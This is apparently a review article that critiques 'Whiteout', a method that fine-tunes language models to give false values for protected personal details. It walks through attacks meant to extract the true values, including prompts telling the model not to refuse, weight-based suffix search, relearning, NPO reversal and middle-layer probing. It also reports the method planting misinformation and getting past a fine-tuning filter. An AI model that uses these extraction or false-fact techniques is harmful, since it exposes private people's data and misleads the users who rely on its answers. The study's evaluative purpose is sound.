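The researchers attacked protected versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Phi-3-mini. Five attacks used only prompts:

- telling the model not to refuse and to give the true value
- rejecting each answer and asking for another
- insisting on a valid answer, such as a real address
- supplying part of the answer, such as the birth year or city, and asking for the rest
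- pairing the question with one about an unprotected person

After about ten requests for a different answer, the models mostly repeated themselves. A sixth attack used the weights to search automatically for extra text that would make the model reveal the value. Ha and colleagues point out that such attacks usually work by overcoming a refusal, and a model protected with Whiteout doesn't refuse.

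Two kinds of 4-bit quantization also failed to recover the true values. The researchers attribute this to Whiteout's use of ordinary fine-tuning. A more likely reason is that the weight changes were large enough to survive rounding, since the learning rate was five times the typical rate for MUSE.

In the relearning attack, the attacker knew four of the five protected details and fine-tuned the model until it gave all four correctly, but the model still didn't give the fifth. The attack was much smaller than Deeb and Roger's, which trained on hundreds of known facts. Whiteout also didn't test it on a model unlearned by gradient ascent, so it isn't clear that four examples could have recovered anything from any model.

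The last attacker knew the ten training texts and the learning rate, and tried to reverse the fine-tuning by gradient ascent on those texts, but the model then produced gibberish. Another unlearning method, NPO, might have done better. In *RESTOR* (2024), researchers taught a model false facts and then made it unlearn them. Gradient ascent led to new wrong answers, but NPO restored the model's original accuracy without any text containing the correct facts. The false facts in that study came with surrounding context, unlike Whiteout's short statements, so the result may not apply to Whiteout. But an attacker could easily try NPO on a Whiteout model, even without the original texts, because the model readily outputs the false value when prompted.

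The zeros are also limited evidence because they come from so few protected details. An attack that works on one detail in ten would miss all 15 details in the three models about a fifth of the time ($0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$). Collecting 100 replies about each detail doesn't solve this, because some details may be much easier to recover than others. The researchers had already protected 500 real birthdays in each of these models, so they could have run the attacks on a far larger sample.

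### What the membership test adds

A membership test estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. An attacker can't use it to extract an unknown birthday directly, because it requires a candidate value, but it can help check a deletion. The researchers scored sentences that gave a person's true birthday, the invented one or one of 500 random dates. The score averages the log-probabilities of the least likely fifth of the tokens, which here came mostly from the date.

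Before Whiteout, the true birthdays scored well above all the random dates. Afterwards they scored about the same as the average random date, and the invented birthdays scored above all of them.

The prompt attacks show only which values the model outputs, whereas this test compares the true value's score with the scores of wrong answers. If the true date had stayed just behind the invented one, or had become unusually unlikely, its score should have stood out. The test is therefore the study's best evidence that attacks on the output scores would fail, although it covers only five birthdays per model.

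The researchers also examined one birthday, August 8, 1981, token by token. In Llama 3.2, Whiteout lowered the probability of "August" from 99% to 0.14%. The five most likely months had a combined probability of about 94%, so the other seven averaged roughly 0.9% each, well above August's probability. This gap could be chance, but an attacker could check whether true months tend to become unusually unlikely, as true digits did after gradient ascent.

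### What the loss argument proves

Ha and colleagues offer a proof that Whiteout doesn't need to train against the true value. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the true value and $q$ the probability it gives to the false one. Whiteout minimizes $L_1 = -\log q$. A method that also pushed down the true value would minimize

$$L_2 = -\log q + \log p$$

The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so if training raises $q$ to at least $1-\varepsilon$, then $p$ can be at most $\varepsilon$. This gives

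$$L_2 \le -\log(1-\varepsilon) + \log\varepsilon = -\log\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)$$

The right-hand side falls as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so minimizing $L_1$ also lowers $L_2$. The researchers add that $L_1$ can't fall below zero, whereas $L_2$ can fall without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Training directly on $L_2$ may therefore never converge and could damage the whole model.

The proof covers only single-token values. Even for those, it doesn't establish the study's larger claim that the true value becomes no more likely than any other wrong answer. Suppose the false value has a probability of 0.95, the true one 0.04, and all the others together 0.01. This satisfies the bound with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but an attacker who rules out the false value will get the true one 80% of the time. The membership test is evidence that this doesn't happen.

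The argument also applies only to the model's output. When Patil and colleagues used ROME to teach GPT-J false answers, the true answers almost disappeared from its output but could still be read from its middle layers 99% of the time on CounterFact.

Deeb and Roger built a model with hidden knowledge of this kind. They trained only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays, then applied unlearning to only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, close to the 31% that a model with no knowledge of them could reach. Their relearning attack quickly brought accuracy back to 83%.

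### Could the true value remain in the middle layers?

The GPT-J result may not hold for Whiteout. ROME rewrote a single matrix to change the answer to one prompt. Whiteout uses fine-tuning, which can change weights throughout the network, and its texts state the false value in ten ways, so it has more opportunity to change how the model forms the answer. The GPT-J facts were also public and one token long, while a birthday or address takes several tokens. Even on GPT-J, the same attack found far fewer of the true answers on zsRE.

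Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Believe It or Not* that fine-tuning can change a model more deeply than editing. They taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, using either the editing method AlphaEdit or fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents mixed with ordinary web text. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states, to distinguish true statements from false ones. After fine-tuning, the probe usually classified the new fact as true and the original as false, except when the new fact was blatantly implausible. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout the study.

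But Whiteout uses ten short restatements, not thousands of varied documents, and Slocum and colleagues found that variety was a major reason the false facts spread to related questions. They also didn't try to extract the original facts. A model may represent the old answer as false and still contain enough information for an attacker to recover it.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can suppress knowledge without removing it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* cites a 2024 study in which unlearning by fine-tuning changed how strongly neurons in the final layers were active, but left those neurons' columns of $W$, and the knowledge stored in them, intact. If Whiteout works the same way, the true birthday could still be readable in earlier layers.

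Testing directly whether the true value was removed would be fairly easy. The researchers invented some of the values and trained the models on them, so each original model, which was not trained on them, can serve as a comparison. They could supply the start of the answer, use the logit lens at every layer, and rank the true value among hundreds of random ones. If the protected model never ranked the true value higher than the original model did, this would be stronger evidence of removal than any of the ten attacks provides.

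### Other overwriting methods under attack

Deeb and Roger tested overwriting in their relearning experiments by training the model on statements giving each of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, then running their usual attack. As with the other methods, the attack recovered most of the facts learned in pretraining. For invented birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35%, about what guessing would give.

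This contrast matters because the three models in Whiteout's attack tests had also learned many of their private details by fine-tuning. The comparison isn't exact, because Deeb and Roger used several wrong answers per question and their overwriting hid the facts less well to begin with. But Whiteout's relearning result would be more convincing if the researchers repeated it on birthdays the models learned in pretraining.

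Attacks on edited models have also recovered original facts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a sparse mask, which switches off a small part of the network, can undo ROME-style edits. A mask trained on a few edits also recovered the original facts behind edits not used in its training. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes edited models that give the new answer to a plain question but return to the old one in certain contexts. The study traces this partly to later attention layers, which add information about the original answer back into the prediction. Whiteout's fine-tuning may avoid both weaknesses, but the published attacks don't test for either.

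An attacker can also give the model a list of possible answers. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, tested this on WHP+, which trains a model on passages about other people with the target's name substituted for theirs. On questions with five options, Llama-3.1-8B chose the true answer 74% of the time before the training and 37% afterwards, compared with 20% for guessing. For one pair of people, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Whiteout might do better because it promotes one false value instead of many. Its membership test makes a similar comparison, but a multiple-choice test would still be a useful addition.

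### Should a model give false answers about real people?

Patil and colleagues ruled out false answers as a practical option because nobody wants a model to answer sensitive questions wrongly. To address the risk of harm, Ha and colleagues choose false values that shouldn't endanger anyone else, and expect the developer to act only on a verified request from the person concerned. They also argue that having the model refuse to answer leaves the true value in it for someone to extract.

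This is a reasonable answer about harm, but it doesn't fully address the concern about honesty. Someone who asks for a public figure's birthday gets a confident false date, with no sign that it is false. The public figure's consent doesn't help the person who relies on that answer. The case for Whiteout is much stronger for a private home address, which strangers rarely have a good reason to ask for.

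Making the false values harmless also makes some of them easy to detect. An invented birthday is harder to spot, but anyone can check that an address or email domain doesn't exist and may then infer that the person asked for protection.

The same method can insert ordinary misinformation. With five texts, the researchers made Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 place the White House in Salt Lake City and date the start of the First World War to 1873. They recommend moderating fine-tuning data and checking who is making a request. OpenAI's service already rejected ten of their attempted changes, including one to Hillary Clinton's birthday, but accepted a false birthday for Abraham Lincoln. People can fine-tune open models on their own computers without any such filtering.

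Sun, Manakul and colleagues propose a method meant to make the model uncertain instead of wrong. They generate 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about a person and train the model to give every option the same probability. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 93% of open-ended questions about the people it had unlearned, and its accuracy on new multiple-choice questions fell to 19%, about the level of guessing.

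The model did less well on yes-or-no questions, a format it hadn't trained on. When forced to choose, it answered yes to 78% of true answers and to 58% or 66% of false ones, depending on the set. The test included only 23 true answers, and some of them, such as a nationality, may be guessable from the person's name. But the gap could also mean that the model still holds some of the information.
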